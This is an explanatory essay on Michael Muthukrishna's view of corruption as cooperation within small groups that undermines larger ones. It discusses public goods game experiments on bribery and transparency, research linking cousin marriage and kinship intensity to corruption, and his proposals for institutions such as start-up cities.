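# Michael Muthukrishna on cooperation, corruption and institutions under technological change

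## How small-scale cooperation can undermine large-scale cooperation

Michael Muthukrishna is an economic psychologist with professorships at the London School of Economics and New York University, according to his LSE profile, *Dr Michael Muthukrishna*. He trained as an engineer before moving to psychology, and he works on cultural evolution, the study of how beliefs, norms and skills change as people learn selectively from one another and some variants spread. Within that field, he has developed a theory that corruption is cooperation within a small group, such as a family or a pair of friends, that undermines cooperation within a larger one, such as a state.

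Cultural evolution follows the same logic as genetic evolution. In Mindscape's *Michael Muthukrishna on Developing a Theory of Everyone*, a podcast interview about his book, Muthukrishna said that any evolving system needs variation, transmission that does not lose too much, and selection. Culture varies because people do things differently for all sorts of reasons. People transmit it by copying, often without understanding what they copy, and select by copying those who are successful, expert or already copied by others. He gave the example of an experiment in which a researcher pokes a stick into the top of a box and then into its side, where the reward is. The box is transparent, so the first poke visibly does nothing. Chimpanzees skip that poke, but children copy both. People who learn this way can keep a norm for generations even if few of them could explain its purpose.

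In his July 2017 essay *Bribery, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, Muthukrishna applied this idea to familiar offences. A leader who gives his daughter a government contract cooperates with his family at the expense of the state. A manager who hires her friend cooperates with the friend at the expense of better applicants. A bribe benefits both the person who pays it and the person who takes it. In each case, the smaller group also finds it easier to cooperate, and most of the theory explains why.

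### The dilemma in numbers

In this literature, cooperating means giving something up in a way that helps others. Researchers often study it with the public goods game, in which players choose how much money to put into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, whatever each put in. Suppose five players have 10 each and the experimenter doubles the pool. If all of them contribute everything, the pool of 50 becomes 100 and each ends with 20. If one player contributes nothing, the other four's 40 becomes 80 and everyone receives 16. The free-rider also keeps his original 10, so he ends with 26. If all five reason as he does, each ends with the 10 they started with.

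Each unit a player contributes returns 2 units to the group but only 0.4 to that player. Individual and group interests conflict in this way whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players. Muthukrishna reports that people in Western samples begin by contributing about half their money, but contributions fall towards zero as players notice that they earn more by holding back. Anything that sustains cooperation has to change these individual payoffs.

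### What holds groups together, and up to what size

In *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, Joseph Henrich of Harvard University and Muthukrishna (2021) review candidate explanations for cooperation. They start from the general condition that helping can last if enough of the help goes to other helpers. Cooperation holds when β × *b* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit delivered and β is how strongly help favours other helpers.

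In kin selection, genes that lead an animal to favour its relatives can spread because relatives are likely to carry copies of them. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as *r* × *b* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is their coefficient of relatedness: 0.5 for a full sibling, 0.25 for a nephew, 0.125 for a first cousin. The benefit to a cousin must therefore be more than eight times the cost. Among strangers, *r* is close to zero, so the required benefit is implausibly large. Kin selection holds families together, but where it seems to extend to in-laws or distant relations, Henrich and Muthukrishna find that norms usually reinforce it.

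Direct reciprocity, or helping those who help you, does not require shared genes. It works between two people who meet repeatedly, since each can respond to a betrayal by withdrawing help. In a group of fifty, this punishment can't be targeted, because anyone who stops contributing in order to punish one free-rider also hurts the forty-eight who did nothing wrong.

Reputation, which theorists call indirect reciprocity, extends cooperation further because third parties reward cooperators. In a model by Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd, people play a public goods game and then meet in pairs, where one can help the other. A player can refuse to help a non-contributor without losing good standing. The player who refuses keeps what they would have given, so free-riders lose out without anyone making a sacrifice to punish them. In 2021, Henrich and Muthukrishna accepted this as one route to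 large-scale cooperation but warned that reputations at different scales could conflict.

Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) later built a model of that conflict in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*. Players contribute either to a pool for the whole society or to a pool for their own local group, then meet within the local group for mutual aid. In one illustration with five local groups, everyone gets a return of 3 if all contribute to the society's pool, but only 2 if all contribute to their local pools. Contributing costs the same either way. If one local group switches to its own pool, its members get 2 from that pool and still draw four-fifths of the society's return, 2.4, for a total of 4.4. The other groups have the same incentive to switch, and once all have done so, everyone gets 2. For contributions to the society's pool to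 last, it would have to return more than the five local pools combined, which here means more than 10. This threshold rises with the number of local groups.

Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, objected to the assumption that mutual aid happens only inside the local group. In their experiment, players often met members of other groups, and these outsiders gave more help to people who had contributed to the common pool than to people who had contributed only locally. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Reply to Gross et al*, conceded that society-wide cooperation would be more stable if people dealt with outsiders more than with their own group, but called that unrealistic, partly because a local group is by definition the people one deals with most. That definition does little to resolve the disagreement, because the share of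 dealings that cross group lines surely differs between a mountain valley and a port, and neither model measures it.

Peer punishment directly changes the payoff from free-riding. In the five-player game, a free-rider gains 6 by holding back, so a fine above 6 removes the temptation. If players can pay 1 to take 3 from somebody else, one of them can impose that fine for a little over 2. If the free-rider then starts contributing, the other four each go from 16 to 20, including the three who paid nothing towards the punishment. Each player would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else, which is called second-order free-riding. The problem is worse in larger groups. In a group of a hundred where contributions are also doubled, reforming one free-rider gains each of the others 0.2, while imposing the fine costs more than 3. Punished players may also take revenge.

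In the essay, Muthukrishna likened peer punishment to life in a small village, where people deal with a thief themselves. The 2021 review complicates that comparison. Across 33 communities in 15 subsistence societies, people in large communities were much more willing to pay to punish an unfair offer than people in small ones. In one such game, 85 per cent of Fijian villagers accepted an offer of a tenth of the money, whereas more than 70 per cent of non-student Americans rejected it. A kind of reputation keeps order in the Fijian village instead. When one family broke a norm against working on Sundays, it lost its good standing. Someone then stole its cooking pots, someone burned one of its fields, and the neighbours showed little concern. The punishers were rivals with old grudges, and they profited from punishing the family.

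Under institutional punishment, one appointed authority collects taxes and spends them on punishing free-riders. With a single punisher, nobody can leave the work to someone else, and revenge is less of a danger. This is the mechanism that scales to a state with police and courts, and in the standard models a stronger authority sustains more cooperation. Those models don't let players bribe the authority not to punish them, and Muthukrishna's bribery game adds that option.

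Reputation and punishment can sustain any costly behaviour, whether foot-binding or tax-paying, so they don't explain why a group's norms should be good ones. Henrich and Muthukrishna therefore add competition between groups with different norms. A more cooperative group may win wars, attract migrants, raise more children, survive a drought that scatters its neighbours, or be imitated by other groups. The condition for cooperation to spread this way again looks like Hamilton's rule, *R* × *b* > *c*, but here *R* = *F*/(1 − *F*), where *F* is the share of cultural variation that lies between groups. Among four neighbouring Kenyan peoples, *F* is roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so the benefit must be more than about nine times the cost at the low end and four times at the high end. The genetic equivalent of *F* for African peoples is about 0.002, which would require a benefit about 500 times the cost.

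Some evolutionary psychologists distrust any appeal to selection between groups. Henrich and Muthukrishna answer that they use it only to explain which of many stable norms spread, while reputation and punishment deal with free-riders inside a group. That seems logically right, but the field evidence is more open to dispute. In the Kenyan study of 759 people, participants were more willing to cooperate with groups that were culturally closer to their own. Competition between groups would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for people like oneself. Laboratory studies in which rivalry between groups raises contributions give the theory firmer support, though they last hours and the theory concerns changes over centuries.

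### An invented case of nepotism

Suppose an official can spend 1 unit of his own resources to steer a job to his nephew. The nephew gains 8 units, and the public loses 20 because it gets a worse employee. Hamilton's rule favours the act, because the nephew's gain multiplied by his relatedness to the official (0.25 × 8 = 2) is more than the 1 unit the official spends. But the combined result for all three is a loss of 13 units (8 − 1 − 20 = −13). The official doesn't need to calculate any of this, since the rule describes which genes spread over generations and he acts out of fondness for his nephew.

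The public loss hardly restrains the uncle, because it is spread over a million citizens and his share is only 0.00002. His reputation may even improve if the people whose opinion he cares about are relatives who think an uncle should help his family. An expected penalty of more than 1 would outweigh the pull of kinship, but whoever has to impose it also has relatives to favor.

### Why the working state is the puzzle

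Muthukrishna thinks corruption needs little special explanation. Humans and other animals both favour kin and return favours, and mathematical models of both behaviours are long established. He is more puzzled that he can buy coffee from a stranger without fear of poison, or ride a packed underground train that would end in carnage if the passengers were chimpanzees. Human societies have also grown from small communities to vast states in about 12,000 years, too fast for relatedness to explain, and at very different rates.

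Muthukrishna thinks that better institutions, the usual explanation for why some countries succeed, are only part of the answer. He argues that written rules rest on norms, such as the belief that the law binds the leader as well as everyone else. Liberia modelled its institutions on those of the United States, but when he wrote, the United States ranked 10th on the United Nations Human Development Index and Liberia 177th. He also uses the example of tax. The American and British authorities could not prosecute mass evasion, yet most people pay because the system seems fair and others appear to be paying. Liberia's case shows that copying the rules is not enough, but it is a weak test of whether norms were the missing part, since the two countries also differ in wealth and Liberia has a history of civil war.

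### Does the definition fit?

A treasurer who secretly moves public money into her own account is corrupt by any ordinary standard, but she cooperates with nobody. Muthukrishna's cases are nepotism, cronyism and bribery, which all take at least two people, and the essay does not discuss embezzlement. Calling the treasurer a group of one would make the word "cooperation" meaningless. She is better described as a free-rider in a public goods game, which the theory can accommodate, although its definition of corruption excludes her. Many real embezzlers fit that definition well enough, because they need a colleague to sign the papers or a cousin to hold the money.

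The definition also seems too broad. Nichola Raihani, a psychologist who likewise treats nepotism and bribery as cooperation, describes a case in Next Big Idea Club's *The Social Instinct*. Up to 150 ride-hailing drivers at Reagan airport in Washington switch off their apps together as a plane lands, wait for the apparent shortage to push fares up, and switch the apps back on. The drivers are cooperating at the passengers' expense. Most people would call this price-fixing or sharp practice, but would hesitate to call it corruption, because the drivers hold no office and have betrayed no trust. A strike has the same structure. The definition seems to be missing something about duty to the larger group.

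Schnell and Muthukrishna write that cooperation at one scale can count as defection at another. An official who refuses to favour his nephew may be a traitor to his family. Adding up gains and losses does not settle which group should come first. If the public lost only 5 in the invented case, the favour would leave everyone together better off by 2, and it would still be nepotism. The larger group is not always in the right, either. When a prisoner's friends bribe a guard in a murderous state, they are cooperating on a small scale against a large one. Muthukrishna proposes what he calls a law of cooperation, on which groups settle at the size where each member's return on energy would be no higher in a larger or a smaller group. That is a claim about which scale will last. His preference for the larger scale rests on a separate judgement, mostly about efficiency and merit, which many readers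 will share but which the evolutionary theory does not supply.

Economists more often describe corruption as an agent cheating a principal. The public, or a minister, entrusts a task to an official who knows more than they do about how he performs it, and he exploits that advantage for his own benefit. The treasurer fits this account easily, and it also identifies what the airport drivers lack. Its weakness is that it requires an honest principal to monitor the agent, and where ministers also take a cut, there may not be one.

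Muthukrishna does not address the principal–agent view by name in the essay, but his argument about Liberia and taxes partly answers it, because he denies that rules and penalties are enough on their own and calls corruption "a feature of a society not individuals". The two accounts are easy to combine, since nepotism becomes an agency problem once the official's own payoff includes a quarter of the nephew's gain. They differ on transparency. If the problem is that the principal cannot see what the agent does, more transparency should help almost anywhere. Muthukrishna expects it to help only where people already hold a norm against bribery. Elsewhere, he argues, people learn from it that everyone pays bribes, and how much.

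## What the bribery experiment found

Muthukrishna's doubts about transparency draw on a laboratory experiment. In *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017) modified the public goods game with an appointed punisher so that players could also pay the punisher. They recruited 274 people, with an average age of 21, from a Canadian subject pool open to the public; 158 had an East Asian background and 63 were European Canadians.

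### The rules

Participants played anonymously at separate computers in groups of four to seven. In each round everyone received 12 points and paid 2 in tax, and the software picked one member at random as leader. Each of the other players decided how many of their remaining 10 points to keep, put into a common pool or give to the leader. The instructions called points given to the leader a contribution, never a bribe. The leader could also put points into the pool.

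The leader then saw what each player had done, but not their names, and chose one response to each: do nothing, accept the payment, or take points away. Taking points away used up tax money, which the leader could not keep. A leader who punished a player or did nothing had to return that player's payment, so a player whose bribe was accepted could not be punished that round. The comparison game had the same rules but no payments to the leader.

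Each group's economy and leader strength stayed the same throughout. Each point in the pool returned 0.6 points to every member in rich groups and 0.3 in poor groups. For each tax point spent, a strong leader removed 3 points from a player and a weak leader removed 1. There were 56 groups, about 14 for each of the four combinations.

Besides the comparison game and the plain bribery game, the experiment had three versions with an anti-corruption measure. Under partial transparency, players saw how much the leader had put into the pool. Under full transparency, they also saw each player's contribution and bribe and the leader's response, still without names. Under leader investment, the leader had to put all 10 points into the pool, an idea loosely based on Singapore, which links ministers' pay to national output. Each group played four of the five versions in random order, for at least ten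 rounds each. Participants earned 15 Canadian cents a point for ten randomly chosen rounds, plus $10 for turning up, so the 10 points a player controlled in a round were worth $1.50.

### When a bribe pays

Contributing 1 point to the pool costs a player 0.7 points in a poor group and 0.4 in a rich one, because part of it comes back. Giving the leader 1 point costs the full point. A selfish player does neither without a threat of punishment, and a bribe is worthwhile only if it costs less than the punishment it prevents. In a group of five, the leader has 10 tax points to spend. By using them to punish the other four players equally, a weak leader can take 2.5 points from each and a strong leader can take 7.5. A player who expects such a fine gains from any smaller bribe that the leader accepts.

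For a selfish leader, accepting is easy. By the time the leader chooses, the players have already filled the pool, so punishing someone earns nothing in that round, while accepting a bribe of 3 earns 3. A leader who keeps his own 10 points ends the round with

10 + *m* × *C* + *B*,

where *C* is the total in the pool, *B* is the total of accepted bribes and *m* is 0.3 or 0.6. Since *m* is below 1, a leader who can frighten people into parting with their points would rather have them as bribes. If four players each give up 10 points, the leader gets 40 in bribes, but only 12 or 24 if the points go into the pool. Muthukrishna and colleagues therefore predicted that stronger leaders would raise contributions in the comparison game and lower them in the bribery game.

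In their formal model, leaders also gain from punishing low contributors. This result comes from holding the players' payoffs fixed while changing the fines, which looks like a mistake because a fine lowers the payoff of whoever pays it. The comparison between bribes and contributions does not depend on that step.

The payoffs also complicate the idea that a bribe is cooperation between two people. Suppose a player can satisfy the leader by either contributing 10 points or paying a bribe. In a poor group, the player loses 7 points by contributing and the leader gains 3, so both prefer any bribe between 3 and 7. In a rich group, the player loses 4 and the leader gains 6, so no bribe is better for both. Bribes in a rich group leave the pair worse off in total than honest contributions would, so collecting them is closer to extortion than to cooperation.

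### What bribery did to contributions

Players contributed 25 per cent less when bribery was possible, an average fall of 1.4 points out of 10, or about $2.10 over the ten paid rounds. The fall was 0.43 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.38 to 0.49). A standard deviation measures how widely contributions vary, and here it is a little over 3 points. The table shows differences in standard deviations. Its top row compares the bribery game with the game without bribes, and the other rows compare each anti-corruption measure with the plain bribery game.

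| Change in contributions | Poor, weak leader | Poor, strong leader | Rich, weak leader | Rich, strong leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery becomes possible | −0.21 | −0.53 | −0.39 | −0.57 |
| Partial transparency | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Full transparency | −0.01 | +0.47 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Leader investment | −0.25 | +0.36 | +0.24 | +0.36 |

Bribery lowered contributions everywhere, and by more in rich groups than in poor ones with equally strong leaders. But Muthukrishna thinks people in rich countries notice the loss less. He suggests that corruption might leave a rich city with 20 schools instead of 25, and a poor one with 1 instead of 3.

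Bribery also did more damage under strong leaders, especially in poor groups, where the loss rose from 0.21 to 0.53. Strong leaders raised contributions only slightly when bribery was impossible and clearly lowered them when it was possible. Strong leaders' odds of accepting a bribe were about twice those of weak leaders (odds ratio 2.14, interval 1.18 to 3.36), and their odds of doing nothing were less than a third as high (0.29, interval 0.10 to 0.50). They also extracted larger bribes. The direction is convincing, though the intervals are wide. Leaders of both kinds still punished people for contributing little, which the model does not predict once bribes are available. Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that participants brought norms about fairness or corruption into the laboratory.

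These rules let free-riders bribe their way out of a deserved fine, but they also let leaders extort people who had contributed everything. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023), in *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*, separated these two uses of bribery in an experiment with 244 students in Argentina. Each group had three citizens and an official who kept the role for 20 rounds. Citizens could contribute up to 20 points to a pool and then offer the official a fixed bribe of 5 points. An official who accepted could not punish that citizen. In some groups, officials could fine people only up to the amount they had withheld from the pool, so full contributors could not be fined. In others, officials could fine anyone.

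Where officials could both take bribes and fine anyone, contributions were almost 4 points, or nearly 40 per cent, lower than in groups with neither problem. High contributors who offered no bribe lost about 4 points more to punishment than those who offered one. Where the rules protected contributors, bribery did not reduce the average contribution. People who bribed contributed about 4 points less than people in the same game without bribery, but people who did not bribe contributed about 3.5 points more.

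Freidin and colleagues had roughly 15 groups per treatment, so they could have missed a modest effect, and they had expected bribery to do harm in the protected groups too. But their pilot sessions under protective rules had also shown no harm. If they are right, strong leaders in Muthukrishna's game were a problem less because their fines were large than because they could fine people who had done nothing wrong. His experiment could not separate the two explanations, because all his leaders could fine such people.

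### Where the players had lived

Muthukrishna and colleagues also asked participants where they had lived and which ethnic group they identified with. They scored each country on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, reversed so that a higher score means more corruption. For each participant, they averaged the scores of the countries the person had lived in and, separately, the scores of the countries of the person's heritage. The odds that a leader accepted a bribe were 1.22 times as high for each standard deviation increase in the lived-in average (interval 1.01 to 1.44), but 0.65 times as high for each standard deviation increase in the heritage average (0.54 to 0.79).

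The researchers describe the first figure as an effect of "growing up in a more corrupt society", but the score counts every country a person had lived in, at any age. The interval almost reaches 1, which would mean no effect, and the effect appears only after the analysis controls for a separate heritage score. The two scores correlate at 0.67. It is also unclear whether the figure describes the players' history or the leaders'. The supplement defines a score for each, and the published table reports the player's. Read literally, the table shows that leaders accepted more bribes from players who had lived in corrupt countries, perhaps because those players offered more. The researchers treat the result as a finding about the leaders, who took the bribes.

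The statistical evidence for the heritage result is stronger, but the result is harder to explain. It came mainly from Canadian-born participants. They may have been resisting a stereotype about their families' countries, or their parents may have emigrated partly because they disliked corruption. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

As evidence from outside the laboratory, Muthukrishna and colleagues cite a study in which diplomats from high-corruption countries ran up more unpaid parking violations. They also planned to run their own game in other countries. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) reports a different bribery game in nine countries. Norms about taking bribes correlated with national scores on the corruption index, and Americans were the least accepting of it. This is consistent with the view that norms differ between countries,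 but nine countries is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show whether migrants carry those norms with them. Much larger samples are practical. *Conditional bribery* (2023) reports an online game with 5,582 people across 18 nations, though it studied bribery across borders.

### Why transparency backfired

Full transparency raised contributions in three of the four settings. It worked best in poor groups with strong leaders, where it brought contributions to within 0.06 standard deviations of their level in the game without bribery, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. In poor groups with weak leaders, full transparency had no effect, and partial transparency lowered contributions by 0.10 standard deviations.

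That is about a third of a point out of 10, worth 5 cents. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but it is one of twelve comparisons between an anti-corruption measure and the plain bribery game, and a false positive among that many would be unsurprising. The evidence that transparency fails to help in this setting is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

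These results don't fit well with the explanation in Muthukrishna's essay, that transparency shows people how common bribery is. Only full transparency showed anyone the bribes, and it had no effect in poor groups with weak leaders. Partial transparency, the version that backfired, showed only the leader's contribution to the pool. Max Beilby, a business psychologist, noted in *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* (Nautilus, 2017) that the paper does not make clear why partial transparency did worse than full.

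The paper itself gives an explanation that fits partial transparency better. Leaders have no selfish reason to contribute because nobody can punish them, so players see their leader give little. A weak leader cannot then use fines to push contributions back up. In rich groups with strong leaders, the researchers suggest, both high and low contributions may be stable, and information can help a group settle on the better outcome. In poor groups with weak leaders, only low contributions and bribery are stable, so information cannot help in this way.

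Leader investment backfired more strongly, with an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. A leader forced to put 10 points into a poor group's pool gets only 3 of them back, and the researchers think leaders made up the loss by taking bribes. They put the detailed results in the supplement because forced investment gives a leader an unusually large stake in the pool when the group is small.

The game also leaves out much of what makes transparency useful outside a laboratory. Players who saw a leader take bribes could not vote the leader out, report the offence or refuse to deal with that person again. Leaders were anonymous, and the software drew a new one each round. When a newspaper exposes a corrupt minister, voters and prosecutors can act on the report. The game's ten or so rounds also left little time for a norm to change. In *Corruption made visible*, a commentary in the same journal,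 Milinski (2017) accepted that anti-corruption strategies can help, fail or backfire. Muthukrishna and colleagues urged great caution in applying the results. When the researchers asked 194 participants what kind of game they would prefer, most wanted transparency, and most also wanted to keep the option of bribery.

A more recent experiment casts doubt on the idea that news of bribery spreads bribery. Corrado, Corrado and Marazzi (2025), in *Transparency reduces bribery by shaping beliefs in a public goods experiment*, required players to contribute at least a third of their money to a pool unless they successfully bribed a computerised bureaucrat. Each round, the computer carried out one randomly selected player's decision whether to bribe. In some groups only that player learned the outcome, and in others everyone did. Players chose to bribe 61 per cent of the time when the outcome was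 private and 46 per cent when it was public. They also expected fewer others to bribe when it was public, though they overestimated the number in both conditions.

Contributions hardly differed, at 42.5 per cent of players' money in the private condition and 40.4 per cent in the public one. So publicity reduced bribery but did not raise contributions, the outcome Muthukrishna and colleagues used to judge transparency. Corrado and colleagues also replaced the leader, who could grow rich on bribes, with a computer, so their players never faced the weak human leader of the 2017 game. A closer test would again use poor groups with weak leaders, and would show some groups only the bribes and others only the leader's contribution.

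## Evidence from families and states, and his proposals for institutions

If cooperation within small groups undermines cooperation in larger ones, countries with strong family and clan ties should have more corruption, and Muthukrishna thinks they do. In his 2017 essay, which ProMarket republished, he wrote that nepotism is unsurprising in family-oriented cultures such as India and China, as is cronyism in Australia, "a country of mates". He added that breaking down kin networks predicts lower corruption and more successful democracies.

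He relies here on other researchers' studies. In a 2024 Clearer Thinking interview, *Is there a grand unified theory of everyone?*, he credited Henrich, Jonathan Schulz, Jonathan Beauchamp and Duman Bahrami-Rad with finding that the Catholic Church's ban on cousin marriage "destroyed the European tribes" and led to more individualism and democracy. He stated their findings more confidently than they did.

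### The medieval Church and the clan

Intensive kinship is social organisation built on dense family ties, such as clans and cousin marriage. Muthukrishna said that where cousins marry, an uncle has many relationships with his nephew at once, and each brings obligations. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues argue in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019) that such ties helped early farmers unite in larger groups to defend land and organise work. People who grow up with these ties learn loyalty to the group and obedience to elders, and have less reason to trust strangers.

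From late antiquity, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church worked against this system. It banned marriage between cousins, eventually including sixth cousins. Because it also ended polygamy, concubinage and legal adoption, many lineages died out for lack of a legitimate heir. Newly married couples often had to set up their own households. By 1500, small independent families were the norm in much of Europe. The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, shared some of these rules but never adopted the broad bans on cousin marriage and showed little enthusiasm for enforcement.

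Schulz and colleagues worked out how long each country had spent under each Church in the Middle Ages, adjusting for migration after 1500. They compared psychological and behavioural outcomes with this measure, with the rate of cousin marriage, and with an index of kinship intensity that also covers polygamy, clans, shared households and marriage within the community.

Across countries, time under the Western Church correlated at 0.63 with a scale combining 17 outcomes, from individualism to trust in strangers. After controlling for four geographic features, an extra 500 years under that Church was associated with a difference of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations in four of the outcomes, including how far people trust outsiders compared with family and neighbours. The associations with time under the Eastern Church disappeared under the same controls. The theory predicts this if the bans on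 cousin marriage caused the differences, though relatively few countries had an Eastern Church.

Most of these outcomes are attitudes, and only a few measure something close to corruption. One is a survey of business executives in 117 countries about how often relatives hold senior management positions. Another is the unpaid New York parking tickets of diplomats from 149 countries. A third is whether people in 43 countries said they would lie in court for a friend whose reckless driving had killed a pedestrian. Nepotism and unpaid tickets were more common where kinship was more intensive. Answers to the courtroom question had no clear correlation with kinship, perhaps because many of the countries in that small sample were European and had similar family structures.

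### Cousin marriage and corruption

*Kinship, Fractionalization and Corruption* (Akbari, Bahrami-Rad and Kimbrough, 2016) tested the link with corruption more directly. Economists had often blamed corruption on ethnic diversity, but the evidence was mixed. Yemen and Tunisia have little ethnic or linguistic diversity but a lot of corruption. Canada and Pakistan are both diverse, but Pakistan is far more corrupt. Akbari and colleagues propose that the important divisions are often between clans and extended families within an ethnic group.

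Their model starts from the fact that nobody can enforce a bribe in court. A selfish official will take the money and do nothing, because the favour takes effort or carries risk. An official who cares about a relative's gain may keep his side of the bargain. Leaving aside the chance of getting caught and the harm to others, Hamilton's rule applies again, and he does the favour if *r* × *B* > *e*, where *B* is the value of the favour and *e* is the effort or risk to him. Suppose *B* is 12 and *e* is 2. For an ordinary first cousin, *r* is 0.125, so *r* × *B* is 1.5 and the official does nothing. For someone who is his first cousin through both parents, *r* is 0.25, so *r* × *B* is 3 and he does the favour. Marriage within the clan makes such double ties more common. The argument depends on differences between populations in who is related to whom, not on genetic differences between them.

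Akbari and colleagues found more corruption in countries with more cousin marriage, after controlling for other historical influences on development. They found the same pattern across Italy's provinces, where nearly everyone shares a Catholic background. They also ran a bribery game with 849 students in Canada and Iran, in which a bribe could help two players at the expense of a third. The researchers varied which of the three were siblings or came from the same ethnic group. Students in both countries showed favouritism, but among people who were not related, the Iranians showed more. *An Experimental Study of Kin and Ethnic Favoritism* (Akbari, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2020) reports a later version of the game in three countries, where people favoured siblings in all three.

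This fits Muthukrishna's view that favouring one's family needs no special explanation. How far favouritism extends beyond the family seems to vary. But Iran and Canada differ in many ways besides marriage customs, so the comparison does little to explain why the Iranian students behaved differently.

The evidence on democracy comes from Schulz (2016), who found that countries with more cousin marriage have weaker rule of law and are more likely to be autocratic.

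### What came first?

People with corrupt courts and no state pension need relatives for protection and loans. Bad government could therefore keep families close and produce much the same correlations. Strong families also do good in such places. In *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), a news report from Harvard University, Beauchamp denied that less intensive kinship is better and said there are trade-offs. Tight families provide a financial safety net, for example.

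The Church data partly answer this objection, because today's corruption cannot have caused a medieval marriage ban. But the bishops may have been most successful where clans were already weak, or where kings were strong enough to help them. Schulz and colleagues accept that firm causal links are hard to establish without a decisive natural experiment in history.

Economists try to address such problems with an instrumental variable, something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Schulz used the length and extent of the Church bans as an instrument for cousin marriage and found a large effect on democracy. Akbari, Bahrami-Rad and Kimbrough (2019), in *Kinship, fractionalization and corruption*, used exposure to the Church's family policies and older marriage preferences as instruments, and concluded that the link between cousin marriage and corruption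 "could be causal".

The Church, however, did much more than regulate marriage. It ran schools, kept written records and developed a body of law that applied across kingdoms, and any of these might have improved government without changing families. Schulz also used a different instrument, the words that languages use for relatives, and got very similar results that do not depend on Europe alone. This lends some support to the family explanation, though a language's words for cousins may be correlated with other old features of a society.

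Akbari and colleagues point out that cousin marriage has many origins, including farming methods, inheritance rules, geography and parasites, so no single hidden factor is likely to explain the whole pattern. But several of these could also affect corruption directly. Mountains, for example, can make it harder for people to marry outside their valley and for tax inspectors to reach it.

Immigrants' children provide a better test, because they live under the same government whatever their parents' origins. Schulz and colleagues found that adults in Europe whose parents came from places with less intensive kinship were more individualistic and more inclined to trust strangers and treat them fairly. So present-day institutions cannot fully explain these differences. However, bribery showed the reverse pattern in Muthukrishna's own experiment, where leaders accepted fewer bribes when heritage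 scores for corruption were higher. Survey answers about trust may be a poor guide to what people do when offered money.

Marginal Revolution's *Kin-based institutions and economic development* (2022) reports that Bahrami-Rad, Beauchamp, Henrich and Schulz have also compared neighbouring areas within the same country. They linked intensive kinship to weaker economic development, using regional GDP and satellite measurements of night-time light. A shared national government cannot explain differences between these areas. But prosperity is a different outcome from honest administration, and the same few researchers wrote most of these studies, often with overlapping data. The association between kinship and corruption looks solid, but how much of it is causal is still unclear.

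### Weakening one scale and rewarding another

Drawing on this research, Muthukrishna told Clearer Thinking that the way to fight corruption is by "undermining those lower scales of cooperation". His examples are more modest than the Church's campaign. One is a cooling-off period, which makes officials wait before they take jobs in an industry they used to oversee. He also said that Botswana prevents people from working for their own tribes. Both measures limit the influence of personal ties only on public power, so a family could still lend money or look after its old people. They therefore avoid most of Beauchamp's trade-off, but for the same reason the evidence on cousin marriage is of little use in judging whether they work.

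The other half of the advice, which the essay implies but does not state as a rule, is to make cooperation at the larger scale more rewarding. Where people have no easy legal way to make money and the state cannot punish free-riders, Muthukrishna wrote, "bribery really is the right option". On Mindscape, he gave the example of a bus queue in which some people let their friends in ahead of others. If a bus comes every five minutes, everyone else grumbles and puts up with it. If one comes every hour, the same favouritism can divide the people waiting. He therefore wants governments to invest in schools, hospitals and other infrastructure before people have to fight over places, and ultimately in the energy that he thinks growth depends on.

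His experiment only partly supports this, because rich groups responded better to most of the remedies but also lost more to bribery. Higher returns seem to help remedies work but not to remove the temptation to bribe.

He also warns against copying another country's rules without the "invisible cultural pillars" that support them, as he thinks Liberia did. These pillars include a belief in the rule of law and a long time horizon, since people who judge every decision by their immediate needs will not support projects whose benefits arrive decades later. He describes institutions as "hardened or codified norms". Once a norm is well established, a law can make it known to everyone and help them coordinate. A law passed before the norm is established may need far more punishment to enforce, and his example is Prohibition in the United States.

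This seems to leave a badly governed country stuck, because its laws need norms that it does not have. Muthukrishna answers that people who copy others sometimes keep up behaviour that does not benefit them individually. If they do so for long enough, institutions may stabilise it. Suppose traders in a port copy a successful firm that refuses to bribe customs officers, and lose money at first because their cargo waits longer. If the government then starts dismissing officers who delay honest traders, refusing becomes the profitable choice. But if the government is slow to act, the traders will give up.

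### Start-up cities and programmable politics

Muthukrishna's larger proposal is to try new rules in one place before a whole country adopts them. Constitutions and tax codes are hard to rewrite, so he wants governments to give cities more autonomy and let them learn from one another. He calls these start-up cities and cites Hong Kong as an engine of development for China.

He would like such a city to try a land value tax, which falls on the land and not on the buildings or businesses there. An income tax can discourage work and a sales tax can discourage trade, but a land tax does not reduce the supply of land. He thinks the revenue could replace both income and sales taxes. Existing landowners are the main obstacle, and a new city would have fewer of them.

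Estonia's schools are his most detailed example of how a trial might spread. Schools and municipalities there have wide autonomy, so the central government has to offer incentives instead of simply giving orders. Some schools tried a way of teaching mathematics in which pupils learn what calculus is for and let computers do the calculations. Teachers earn more by sharing what they know through an online network, and ideas that work locally spread to the rest of the country. PISA, the OECD's international tests of reading, mathematics and science, provides a clear measure of success. Muthukrishna says that only a few East Asian countries beat Estonia in these tests, and that Estonia spends less per student than the OECD average. However, he also credits a national programme that gave every student access to computers, which weakens the example because the programme was not a local experiment.

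*Cooperative Innovation & Programmable Politics*, an LSE SU Entrepreneurs podcast episode with Muthukrishna, lists this principle among its topics as "Fail locally, learn globally". On Mindscape he attributed the same idea to Justice Louis Brandeis, who described American states as laboratories for democracy. When Arizona tries something, only Arizona suffers if it fails, and other states can copy it if it works.

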